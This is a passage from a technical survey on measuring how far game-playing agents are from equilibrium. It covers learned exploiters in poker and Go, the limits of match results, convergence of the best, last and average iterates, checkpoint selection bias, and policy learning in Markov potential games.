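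The competition programs were surprisingly easy to exploit. In the 2016 competition, fewer than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. The local best response won several big blinds per hand from programs of this kind, including those in second and third place, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling attributed more of the weakness to how the programs grouped similar hands than to their limited choice of bet sizes.

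### Training an opponent

The local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues, in *Approximate exploitability*, replace it with an opponent that learns, so the same method can work in other games. Once the tested agent's strategy is fixed, the agent is just part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. Their training loop works like this:

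1. On each of its turns, the exploiter samples a possible hidden state, such as the other player's cards, from the exact probabilities implied by the agent's strategy and what has happened so far.
2. It simulates play from there, using a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate the outcome of unfinished games. It repeats this many times (800 in the card and dice games) and chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
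3. After each game, the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the final result.
4. The exploiter plays more games with the improved network.

The sampling in the first step prevents the exploiter from acting as if it could see hidden cards, but it also limits the method to games where a program can list all possible hidden states.

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the result with the exact Nash gap. They tested agents that act at random and agents trained with A2C, a simple policy-gradient method.

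| Game | Tested agent | Gap found by the learned exploiter | Exact gap | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | A2C | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |

Versions that stored a separate value for each situation, instead of using a network, found 97% and 99.6% of the random agents' gaps.

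They also compared the learned exploiter with the local best response in hold'em, on three simple strategies. They call the game no-limit, but the results seem to be for limit hold'em, because the exact gap for always calling is twice the exploitability that Johanson and colleagues computed for that game.

| Tested strategy | Learned exploiter | Local best response | Exact gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
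| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Neither the local best response nor the learned exploiter is reliably closer to the true exploitability. The local best response does best against the player who always calls, because it assumes every opponent will do so. The learned exploiter is far better against random play, where planning several moves ahead helps.

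Learning a best response also takes far longer than calculating it exactly, where an exact calculation is possible. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds and learning takes 150 seconds. For chess and Go, training an exploiter took a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI chips.

### A lower bound only

A trained exploiter can't earn more on average than a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the exploiters' average payoffs from the two seats is therefore a lower bound on the Nash gap. As in sample splitting, the payoffs should come from new games played after training.

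Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss −1, and an exploiter that alternates seats wins 600 of 1,000 new games. It earns 0.20 per game on average, so the agent's exploitability is above 0.15 with about 95% confidence. If the exploiter instead loses 600 games, its average of −0.20 is also a lower bound, but a useless one because exploitability can't be negative. The loss could mean that the agent is close to an equilibrium or that the exploiter is bad at finding weaknesses.

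A learned exploiter can fail even when the agent it faces is beatable, as happened in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against successive versions of their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program. The exploiter learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think it never stumbled on a win, so it had nothing to learn from. Even with search, the agent could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, so using Stockfish as the exploiter might have given a better bound. Similarly, in poker, a local best response that can only fold or call wins nothing from a player who always calls, although that player can lose 50 big blinds per hand.

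It is also risky to use lower bounds to rank agents or choose among training checkpoints. The local best response finds 99% of the gap for an agent that always calls but only 65% for one that plays randomly. The agent with the smaller bound may be closer to equilibrium, or it may have weaknesses that the method tends to miss.

### Go programs with large gaps

Timbers and colleagues had more success in Go, where the exploiter learned to beat their AlphaZero agent. The agent won every game against two older Go programs, even when it used its network without any search. Giving it more time to search made the exploit take longer to learn but did not prevent it.

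The exploiter took advantage of the way computers score the game. It kept playing until the board was almost full, while the agent predicted a win for itself. Then both passed, and the exploiter won under the computer's rules. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent. The exploiter's win is a real deviation gain in the game the agent was playing, but it is weak evidence about the agent's skill at Go as people play it.

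A later attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, did not need this loophole. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs easily beat this opponent. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, apparently because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

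If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a 97% win rate is worth 0.94 per game. If that rate holds for both colours, KataGo's Nash gap at those settings is at least 1.88, even though KataGo beats every human professional. The largest possible gap is 2, which is the gap of a program that always resigns on its first move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same attack. Testing only against the old opponents would have suggested that some of the defences had solved the problem.

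The gap is poor at distinguishing strong agents from weak ones in games like Go and chess, where players see the whole board. If an agent always makes the same move in the same position, and some sequence of moves beats it whichever side it plays, its gap is the maximum, however hard those moves are to find. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. By that measure, a strong chess program with one obscure weakness is much better than a program that always resigns, although both have the same gap.

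### Why match results are not enough

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversarial opponent, and the adversarial opponent beats KataGo. When strategies form a cycle like this, an agent's tournament results depend on which opponents it faces. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has two opponents who always play scissors and one who always plays paper. An agent that always plays rock wins twice and loses once, for an average of 0.33, while an agent that mixes evenly averages 0 against everyone. The first agent ranks higher, even though an opponent who notices its pattern can beat it every game and no opponent can exploit the second. If a second paper player replaces one of the scissors players, the ranking reverses.

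Poker provides real examples, because researchers know both the exact exploitability of many older limit hold'em programs and how much they lose to Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues give these figures, in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
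| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did but was much more exploitable. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as the 2011 program, yet the two lost almost the same amount to Cepheus. An equilibrium strategy such as Cepheus is a poor test opponent because it doesn't adapt to anyone's weaknesses. It gains when an opponent takes an action that is bad against equilibrium play, but it gains nothing when an opponent bluffs too often if bluffing and folding are equally good against it. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 per game from the A2C agent, while a best response would have won 2.39.

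The competition results were just as misleading. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 event, beat one of the Hyperborean entries by about 3 thousandths of a big blind per game, though Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399, won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings because it was good at taking money from weak programs.

Match results are also noisy. Over 100,000 games of limit hold'em, the 95% margin of error is about 31 thousandths of a big blind, larger than any loss in the table. Bowling and colleagues got more precise figures by playing each of a million deals twice, with the players swapping seats and cards the second time.

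The main argument for matches is that they may be the only test an ordinary research group can run in very large games. Fan and Farina measured exact exploitability where they could and then turned to matches. In Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game with at least 10⁵³ information sets, their agent averaged 0.152 points per game over 100,000 deals against PerfectDou, the previous best program. In no-limit hold'em, it beat a 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, with a margin of error of 19 thousandths. They don't call this a decisive win. An older version of Slumbot lost whole big blinds per hand to the local best response, so an agent could beat Slumbot by a small amount and still have a very large gap.

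Match results sometimes agree with the gap. Rudolph and colleagues found that, in their five games, the methods with low exploitability also tended to win their matches. They argue that fairly low exploitability usually makes an agent hard to beat in practice. But we can't know whether a new game follows this pattern without measuring the gap.

A match against a fixed opponent is also a weak version of the exploiter test. If any opponent in a tournament wins money from an agent on average, the agent's gap is at least the opponent's average winnings. Training an opponent to beat the agent usually gives a better bound for the same number of evaluation games, but the training can take far more computation than the match.

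## A two-by-two game where the best iterate beats the last: choosing an iterate by its estimated gap

We can use a best response, exact or learned, to measure the gap of one finished strategy. But a learning algorithm produces thousands of joint strategies during a run, and we have to choose which one to keep. Even in a game with two actions per player, an earlier strategy can be far closer to equilibrium than the last.

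### Last, random and best iterates

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, judge a run of T rounds by the gaps of its iterates in three ways:

- The last-iterate measure is the gap of the joint strategy in round T.
- The random-iterate measure is the expected gap of an iterate drawn uniformly from all T rounds, which equals the average of the T gaps.
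- The best-iterate measure is the smallest gap in any of the T rounds.

For example, an algorithm has a best-iterate rate of 1/√T if the smallest gap is at most a constant times 1/√T for every T. The rate is uniform if the same constant works for all games with a given number of actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. A last-iterate guarantee is the strongest of the three because it limits the gap in every round, and a best-iterate guarantee is the weakest. Before this paper, nobody had found an algorithm whose three uniform rates differed, and researchers usually proved a best-iterate rate by proving a random-iterate one.

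### How the last iterate goes wrong

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same seven researchers, presents a game in which the last iterate does badly. The entries are losses to the row player and payoffs to the column player, and δ is a small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
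| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability of row 1 and y the probability of column 1, and take δ = 0.01. The row player's expected loss is 0.5 + 0.01y from row 1 and 1 − y from row 2, and these are equal when y = 0.5/1.01 ≈ 0.495. The column player's expected payoff is 0.51x from column 1 and 1 − x/2 from column 2, and these are equal when x = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990. The only equilibrium is therefore x ≈ 0.990 and y ≈ 0.495. It is fully mixed, meaning that both players use all their actions, but the row player uses row 2 only about 1% of the time.

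Both players learn by optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard method with excellent guarantees in other respects. After each round, a player sees what each of their actions would have cost on average against the opponent's current strategy, without noise. The player adds these costs to a running total for each action, counts the latest round's cost twice as a forecast of the next, and chooses action i with probability proportional to

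exp(−η × total for action i)

where η is the step size. Both players start by tossing a fair coin. With η = 0.1, the update rule gives approximately this path:

| Rounds | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 | Nash gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 130 | rises from 0.5 to 0.99 | falls from 0.5 to 0.08 | falls from 0.25 to 0.004 |
| 130 to 2,600 | almost exactly 1 | rises from 0.08 to 0.5 | between 0.004 and 0.01 |
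| 2,600 to 5,100 | almost exactly 1 | rises from 0.5 to 0.92 | rises from 0.005 to 0.43 |

In the second stage, the row player nearly always chooses row 1. Column 1 then earns 0.51 and column 2 earns 0.50, so the column player moves towards column 1 slowly, taking about 2,500 rounds to return to an even mix. Throughout, row 1 is better for the row player, often by a lot. By round 2,600, the total for row 2 is almost 700 higher than that for row 1, and the probability of row 2 is about 10⁻³⁰.

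Once y passes 0.495, row 2 becomes the better choice, but the row player doesn't switch until the difference of almost 700 is gone. The difference shrinks by less than half a point per round, so this takes another 2,500 rounds. Meanwhile, the column player keeps moving towards column 1 and the gap keeps growing, staying above 0.1 for about 2,100 of these rounds. Then the row player switches, the players return to near their starting point, and the cycle begins again. Later cycles get smaller, so the last iterate eventually converges, but the two slow stages last about ten times as long if δ is ten times smaller.

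Cai and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to a lack of forgetting. Optimistic gradient descent, which they use for comparison, adjusts the probabilities directly instead of keeping totals. Once the probability of row 1 reaches 1, it can't rise further, so additional evidence for row 1 isn't recorded. When row 2 becomes better, the row player soon starts using it, and play spirals in to the equilibrium. A close relative of optimistic gradient descent that uses the same squared penalty but keeps running totals overshoots just as multiplicative weights does. This supports their explanation, since the two gradient methods differ mainly in whether they keep running totals.

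If we stop the example after 5,000 rounds, the result depends heavily on which iterate we keep:

| Choice | Nash gap |
| --- | --- |
| Best iterate (around round 130) | 0.004 |
| Random iterate, on average | 0.13 |
| Last iterate | 0.42 |
| Average iterate | 0.003 |

The last row is the joint strategy in which each player uses the average of their 5,000 strategies.

### Three different rates

These are the uniform rates for the two methods in zero-sum games:

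| | Optimistic multiplicative weights | Optimistic gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last iterate | none | T^(−1/2) |
| Random iterate | no faster than 1/log T | T^(−1/2) |
| Best iterate | T^(−1/6), for two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium | T^(−1/2) |

"None" means that for arbitrarily long runs there is some game, with a small enough δ, in which the last iterate still has a large gap. The last iterate can still converge in each individual game. Cai and colleagues needed only one bad round to prove this, but the random-iterate result required a long block of them. Their 2025 paper proves that the gap stays above a fixed constant for a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ, starting after at most about log(1/δ)/δ rounds. The block therefore makes up at least about 1/log(1/δ) of the run, so the average gap can shrink no faster than 1/log T.

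The logarithm seems to come from a cautious estimate of when the block starts. In the path above, the good and bad stages are about equally long, and both grow in proportion to 1/δ. At this step size, the average gap after about 50/δ rounds should therefore stay above 0.1, however small δ is. If so, optimistic multiplicative weights has no uniform random-iterate rate.

Cai and colleagues prove the best-iterate rate in two phases because it can't follow from the average gap. Let δ be the smallest probability that either player gives to any action at the equilibrium.

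1. In the initial phase, they follow the players until the probability of the row player's main action first reaches its equilibrium value. The gap is then at most about 2δ. Up to that point, the smallest gap so far shrinks roughly as 1/T, regardless of δ.
2. For the whole run, they bound the average gap by a constant times T^(−1/4)/√δ. The sum of the gaps is what the players would have gained in total by best-responding in every round. The proof divides the run into blocks and compares play in each block with a single fixed response. This costs an amount of order 1/δ per block, plus an amount for changes in the best response within the block, which is small because the strategies change slowly. The bound comes from choosing the block length that balances the two costs.

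The smallest gap is no larger than either bound. The first is tight when δ is small and the second when δ is large. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are δ and 0.032/√δ. They are equal at δ = 0.1, so the smaller one never exceeds 0.1, which is a million to the power −1/6.

At a rate of T^(−1/6), halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, improve the rate to T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, for the same class of games, so halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds, as with optimistic gradient descent. They conjecture that the same rate holds in larger games, but neither paper proves a uniform best-iterate rate beyond two actions per player.

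Lazarsfeld and colleagues also explain why progress is slow. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a player rarely uses an action that is part of the equilibrium. Each round reduces this distance by an amount proportional to the sum of the two players' payoff variances, each taken across the actions in that player's current mix. A player who nearly always chooses one action contributes almost no variance. In the example, the distance falls from about 0.64 to 0.62 in the first 130 rounds and by less than 0.001 in the next 4,900.

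The best-iterate guarantee requires both players to start from an even mix. From some starting points close to a pure strategy, every iterate in the first T rounds can have a gap of at least 1/6. The guarantee also bounds the gap but not the distance to the equilibrium. For any T, there is a game in which none of the first T iterates comes within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the equilibrium, even though the smallest gap shrinks at the guaranteed rate. The iterate with the smallest gap may therefore still be far from the equilibrium.

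### Keeping the smallest estimated gap

To benefit from a best-iterate guarantee, someone has to find a good iterate. The natural procedure has four steps:

1. Save the iterates, or a regular selection of them, as candidates.
2. Estimate the gap of each candidate.
3. Keep the candidate with the smallest estimate.
4. Estimate the gap of the chosen candidate again from new samples.

If every estimate is within e of the true gap, the chosen candidate's true gap is at most 2e larger than the smallest true gap. To see why, write G for true gaps and H for estimates, and let c be the chosen candidate and b the best one. Then

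G(c) ≤ H(c) + e ≤ H(b) + e ≤ G(b) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because c has the smallest estimate. The bound can't be improved, because with e = 0.05, a candidate with a gap of 0.10 and one with a gap of 0.20 could both have an estimate of 0.15, and we couldn't tell from the estimates which is better.

The plug-in estimate's upward bias is largest near an equilibrium, so it makes the best candidates look more like the others. A bias that was the same for every candidate would do no harm, because it wouldn't change their order.

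The number of samples needed depends on whether the candidates share them. Suppose the analyst saves every fifth iterate of the 5,000, which gives 1,000 candidates. For any joint action, a simulator returns 1 with probability equal to the matrix entry, and 0 otherwise. The analyst wants a 95% probability that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.1 of the true gaps.

The analyst can draw fresh samples for each candidate and estimate the value of each player's two actions, which requires four averages per candidate, each within 0.05 of its true value. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the four entries of the payoff matrix once, also to within 0.05, and calculate every gap from that matrix. An error of τ in the entries changes any gap by at most 2τ, so both methods give the required accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, they need the following numbers of samples.

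| Method | Averages | Samples for each | Total samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh samples for each candidate | 4,000 | 2,400 | 9.6 million |
| One shared matrix | 4 | 1,015 | about 4,100 |

The shared matrix needs over 2,000 times fewer samples here. Either method guarantees a candidate whose gap is within 0.2 of the smallest, which rules out the last iterate but not one with a gap of 0.2.

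With m actions per player, the shared matrix has m² entries to estimate, while testing 1,000 candidates separately on fresh samples requires 2,000m averages. The shared matrix therefore needs fewer estimates up to about 2,000 actions per player. Beyond that, separate tests need fewer, and if the average gap is known to be small, testing a few candidates drawn at random needs fewer still.

In a small zero-sum game, we could instead solve the shared estimated matrix directly. An equilibrium of that matrix has a true gap of at most 2τ, or 0.1 in this example, which is better than the guarantee for the selected iterate. Selection makes more sense in games where finding an equilibrium is hard but checking a candidate is easy, such as many games with more than two players. It is also useful when the candidates are neural networks and nobody can write down the matrix.

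### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true gap of 0.10, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.2 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate is about 0.035, even though that candidate is no better than the others. An ordinary 95% interval around this estimate would run from about 0 to 0.075 and miss the true gap.

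This is the optimizer's curse again, but in the opposite direction. Taking the maximum over deviations pushes each estimated gap up, while taking the minimum over candidates pushes the selected estimate down, and the two effects need not cancel. If the plug-in bias in this example added 0.05 to every estimate, the selected estimate would be about 0.085, still too low. With a large enough bias, it would be too high, though less so than a typical candidate's estimate.

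Using the same estimated matrix for every candidate doesn't remove the selection effect. Similar candidates then have similar errors, so 1,000 neighbouring iterates give fewer independent chances of an estimate that is too low by luck, but choosing the lowest estimate still favours strategies whose gaps look smaller because of errors in the matrix. Finding an exact equilibrium of the estimated matrix is the extreme case, because it selects from all joint strategies and always gives an estimated gap of 0, whatever the true gap.

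The 2e guarantee still holds after selection because it requires every estimate to be accurate at the same time, including the winner's. But an error bar is invalid if it is calculated as if the analyst had chosen the winner before seeing the data. The analyst can get a valid one by estimating the winner's gap again on new samples, which takes fewer samples than the selection did because there is only one candidate. In the two-by-two game, estimating that gap to within 0.1 takes about 4,100 more samples. If the result is disappointing and the analyst then tries the runner-up on the same samples, those samples have become part of the selection.

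### Selecting checkpoints in a card game

Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* when training programs for GuanDan, a Chinese card game between two teams of two. They selected by match results rather than by the Nash gap, but the statistical problem is the same.

They tested whether an extra training signal would help. The signal, given to the program after each round of a match, was the change in its team's predicted chance of winning the match. For each of five random seeds, they trained one program with the signal and one without it, starting from the same parent program. Each training run had eight iterations and saved a version of the program, or checkpoint, after each one.

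They chose a checkpoint from each run in two steps, using 40 pairs of matches to reject clearly harmful checkpoints and another 200 pairs to choose among the rest. In each pair, the teams swapped sides for the second match, and a program scored 1 for winning both matches, 0 for winning one and −1 for losing both. They held back a further 1,000 pairs until the selection was over. On these, the chosen checkpoint from the first seed averaged 0.143 against its counterpart trained without the signal, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.183.

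Zou and colleagues also retested all five seeds on 500 new pairs. The table shows how much better the program with the signal scored against the parent than the one without it did.

| Seed | Original 200 pairs | 500 new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.182 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.102 |
| 4 | 0.155 | −0.044 |
| 5 | −0.140 | −0.038 |

Seed 4 had the largest advantage on the original pairs and a small disadvantage on the new ones. Seed 5 had the worst original result and improved the most. The average over the five seeds hardly changed, from 0.034 to 0.025, so the new pairs were not simply harder for programs with the signal. Anyone who had picked the best seed on the original pairs and reported its score there would have claimed an advantage that probably didn't exist.

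The locked test measures the chosen checkpoint, not the training method that produced it. When Zou and colleagues repeated the training with five new seeds, the signal helped in none of them, and the average effect was −0.056. The first seed's checkpoint is still a stronger program than its counterpart, but another run with the signal may not produce one like it.

Even the strong checkpoint could have a large Nash gap, as KataGo does. Selecting by the gap would take much more computation here, because it would require training separate exploiters against each checkpoint. Those exploiters would give only lower bounds on its gap.

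### When selection is no help

A best-iterate guarantee ensures only that a good iterate exists, and the players may be unable to tell which one it is. In the two-by-two game, the row player's expected loss is 0.505 around round 130, when the gap is 0.004, and 0.509 in round 5,000, when the gap is 0.42. A player who sees only their own payoffs would hardly notice the difference. With full feedback, each player can calculate their own deviation gain, but the gap is the sum of both gains, so the players have to communicate to find the round where it is smallest.

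The players generally also have to go back to the same round. In Chicken, suppose one saved iterate has the row driver swerving and the column driver going straight, and another has the reverse. Both are equilibria. If each driver picks the iterate in which they go straight, the two drivers crash.

Zero-sum games are an exception. In these games, the gap is the difference between the two players' worst cases, each of which depends on only one player's strategy. Each player can therefore choose the round in which their own worst case was best. In the example, the row player's best strategy comes around round 130 and the column player's around round 2,600. Together, these two strategies have a gap below 0.001, smaller than that of any single iterate in the first 5,000 rounds. But the players need the payoff matrix, or a good estimate of it, to compute their worst cases.

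Storing the iterates is a smaller problem. An iterate of the two-by-two game is two probabilities. The GuanDan network has about five million parameters, so at four bytes each, 1,000 copies take up about 20 gigabytes. With much larger networks, a researcher might have to save checkpoints less often and risk missing the best one.

The most serious objection applies when the payoffs during learning are real. If players bid or trade for 5,000 rounds and then go back to their strategies from round 130, they don't recover what they missed in between. In the example, they could have gained about 630 in total by best-responding in every round. Such players need a guarantee for each round, such as the one in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), which bounds the gap of every strategy they use.

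Selection is much easier to defend for offline training. When one program controls all the players in a simulator, it can save every joint strategy and compare them afterwards. Nobody loses money in the bad rounds, so only the strategy that researchers eventually deploy matters. In a zero-sum game, though, even an offline learner has a simpler option.

### Averaging instead of choosing

In the example, the average iterate has a smaller gap than any single iterate in the first 5,000 rounds, and the players can compute the average without estimating any gaps. They only need to keep a running average of their strategies, so they don't have to store old ones.

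The reason is a classic result about regret, which here means the total payoff of the best fixed action minus the player's own total over the same rounds. Payoffs are linear, so an action's average payoff over all rounds equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. In a zero-sum game, adding the two players' regrets cancels their actual payoffs. Dividing the remainder by T gives the gap of the average iterate, which is the most the column player could earn against the average row strategy minus the least the row player could lose against the average column strategy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this to zero-sum games with more than two players in which payoffs are sums over pairs of players.

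The gap of the average iterate is therefore

(row player's regret + column player's regret) / T.

For optimistic multiplicative weights with two actions per player and a step size of at most 1/2, the two regrets add up to at most 2 × ln(2)/η. With η = 0.1, this is 13.9, so after 5,000 rounds the gap of the average is at most 0.0028 for any δ. The bound shrinks as 1/T, faster than either proven best-iterate rate, and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. The overshoot that gives the last iterate a large gap has little effect on the average, because the rounds with too much probability on column 1 offset the earlier rounds with too little.

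Cai and colleagues also show how the players can use the average while they are learning. In each round, every player runs the original algorithm in the background but plays the running average of its strategies. The players then observe payoffs against the opponents' averages, whereas the algorithm needs payoffs against the opponents' latest background strategies. Because payoffs are linear, each player can recover them:

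latest payoffs = t × payoffs observed in round t − sum of the payoffs recovered in earlier rounds.

The background algorithm therefore behaves exactly as it would have on its own, and each player's strategy in round t is the average iterate after t rounds. The gap of these strategies shrinks as 1/t, with no need to select an iterate. This requires all players to follow the same procedure and to see every action's payoff without noise.

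Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't generally average their strategies. A program can instead save many checkpoints and draw one at random at the start of each game, which gives the average strategy but brings back the need for extra storage. It can also train another network to imitate the average, but this adds its own error.

Outside zero-sum games, the average of the iterates can have a larger gap than any one of them. If a run of Chicken spends half its rounds at each of the two pure equilibria, every iterate has a gap of 0. In the average, both drivers swerve with probability one half. Each then earns 0.5625 but could earn 0.625 by always swerving, so the gap, summed over both drivers, is 0.125.

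## Markov potential games: from a bound on the average gap to one policy

Outside zero-sum games, the average of the iterates can be worse than any of them, and measuring the gap of every iterate can take a lot of computation. In Markov potential games, researchers can prove that the gap is small on average over a run, so drawing a few iterates at random and measuring only those is enough.

### Games with states

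In a Markov game, the players' actions also determine the next state, which could be the positions of all the robots in a warehouse. A policy gives a player's action probabilities in every state, and a joint policy consists of one policy per player. A payoff t steps from now is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later payoffs count for less. With γ = 0.95 and payoffs of at most 1 per step, a player's total discounted payoff is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

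A player's gain from deviating in these games is the difference in total payoff, so it includes the effect of reaching different states later. The two main papers on potential games below define the gap as the largest gain of any player, and we use that definition when discussing them.

Markov games are hard to solve in general. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives methods that need relatively few samples even with many players. These methods find approximate Nash equilibria only in Markov potential games; in other Markov games they find correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the players' actions.

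### One function that tracks every player's gain

A game is a potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Chicken is an example, with a potential of 0 if both drivers swerve, 0.25 if only one goes straight, and −0.25 if both do. When one driver switches from swerving to going straight against a swerver, that driver gains 0.25 and the potential rises by 0.25. If the other driver then goes straight too, that driver loses 0.5 and the potential falls by 0.5, from 0.25 to −0.25.

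Matching pennies has no potential. From any pair of coins, one player gains 2 by switching, and four such switches return the coins to where they started. A potential would rise by 2 with each switch, so it would be 8 higher after four switches, but it must have the same value because the coins are the same.

At a joint strategy where the potential is highest, no player can gain by deviating, because any gain would raise the potential above its maximum. At any joint strategy, a player's gain from deviating is at most the difference between the maximum potential and the current potential.

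In a Markov potential game, the same relation holds between the players' policies and their total discounted payoffs. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same payoff, which then serves as the potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that some Markov potential games contain states where the immediate payoffs form a zero-sum game. It also shows that a game can have a potential in each separate state but none overall, because actions also affect which state comes next.

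### From a rising potential to a small average gap

If one player improves their policy, the potential rises by the amount that player gains. If all the players change at once, it can fall. Suppose both drivers in Chicken always swerve. Each would gain 0.25 by going straight alone, but if both go straight, the potential falls from 0 to −0.25. If each instead goes straight with probability 0.1, their separate gains of 0.025 add 0.05 to the potential, and the risk of a crash subtracts only 0.0075. The gains are proportional to the size of the step, and the loss from changing at once is proportional to its square, so the potential rises if the steps are small enough.

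*Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) proves this by switching the players to their new policies one at a time. Each switch changes the potential by the amount the player would have gained against the old policies, plus a correction for any players who have already switched. A small step size keeps the corrections smaller than the gains.

The potential is bounded, which limits how often the gap can be large. Suppose the potential can rise by at most 1 in total, and each round raises it by at least a tenth of the squared gap. Then the squared gaps over T rounds add up to at most 10. The average gap is at most the square root of the average squared gap, so it is at most √(10/T), which is 0.05 after 4,000 rounds.

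Alatur and colleagues call this average the Nash regret, but papers on zero-sum games also use that name for a different quantity. A small average does not guarantee a small gap in the last round. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium, where each driver swerves with probability 2/3, is a saddle point of the potential. If the drivers start very near it and take small steps in the direction that raises the potential, the gap starts near 0, rises to about 0.083, and falls back to 0 as they approach a pure equilibrium. If the run stops when the gap is near its peak, the last iterate is one of the worst, even though the potential has risen throughout.

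### Independent policy mirror descent

In Alatur and colleagues' method, each player needs only a value for each of their own actions in each state. This value is the expected total payoff from taking the action now and following the current policies afterwards, averaged over what the other players might do. The player then chooses new probabilities that favour actions with higher values, with a penalty for moving far from the old probabilities. This distance can be defined in two ways, which lead to different updates and different bounds on the number of rounds needed for an average gap of at most ε.

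| Distance | Update in each state | Sufficient number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared Euclidean | Add η × value to each probability, then return to the nearest valid probabilities | 288φ²κ × (total number of actions) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Kullback–Leibler | Multiply each probability by exp(η × value), then rescale | 12φ²κ√N / ((1 − γ)⁴cε²) |

Here η is the step size, N is the number of players, φ is the largest magnitude of one step's contribution to the potential, and κ measures how hard it is to reach all the states. The total number of actions is the sum of the players' individual action counts, so it is 80 for 16 players with five actions each, although they have 5¹⁶ joint actions.

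The main improvement is the √N in the second bound. Going from 4 players to 16 multiplies the first bound by four and the second by two, if nothing else changes. But the second bound also contains c, the smallest probability that any player gives to their best actions in any state during the run. With 16 players and five actions each, the second bound is smaller only if c is above about 0.002. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that c can be very small. To show that c is positive, they assume that the update's resting points are isolated. This assumption fails, for example, if a player has two identical actions that are better than all the others, because any division of probability between them can be a resting point.

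The second bound may also need a correction. The proof that the potential increases requires a step size of at most (1 − γ)²/(φ√N), but the theorem uses (1 − γ)/(2φ√N), which is larger whenever γ is above 1/2. With the smaller step, the bound would probably be about five times larger at γ = 0.9, but its √N factor would not change.

Neither bound is a practical guide to how long to run the algorithm. With 16 players, five actions each, γ = 0.9, φ = κ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the first gives 92 billion rounds. Both also assume that players know their action values exactly. Alatur and colleagues leave the case where players estimate these values from samples, and a guarantee for the last iterate, to future work.

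### Learning from sampled play

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives bounds for players who learn from samples. It also allows goals that aren't sums of payoffs, such as visiting all parts of an area equally often. Such a goal must be a concave function of how often the players visit each state and take each action there.

Each player repeatedly estimates the slope of their own payoff with respect to their action probabilities and takes a small step uphill. In general, a zero slope doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, as the quantum-circuit example showed. Barakat and colleagues prove that it does in these games, because the players adjust the probabilities directly and every state has some chance of being visited. A player with almost no slope left to climb is therefore close to a best response.

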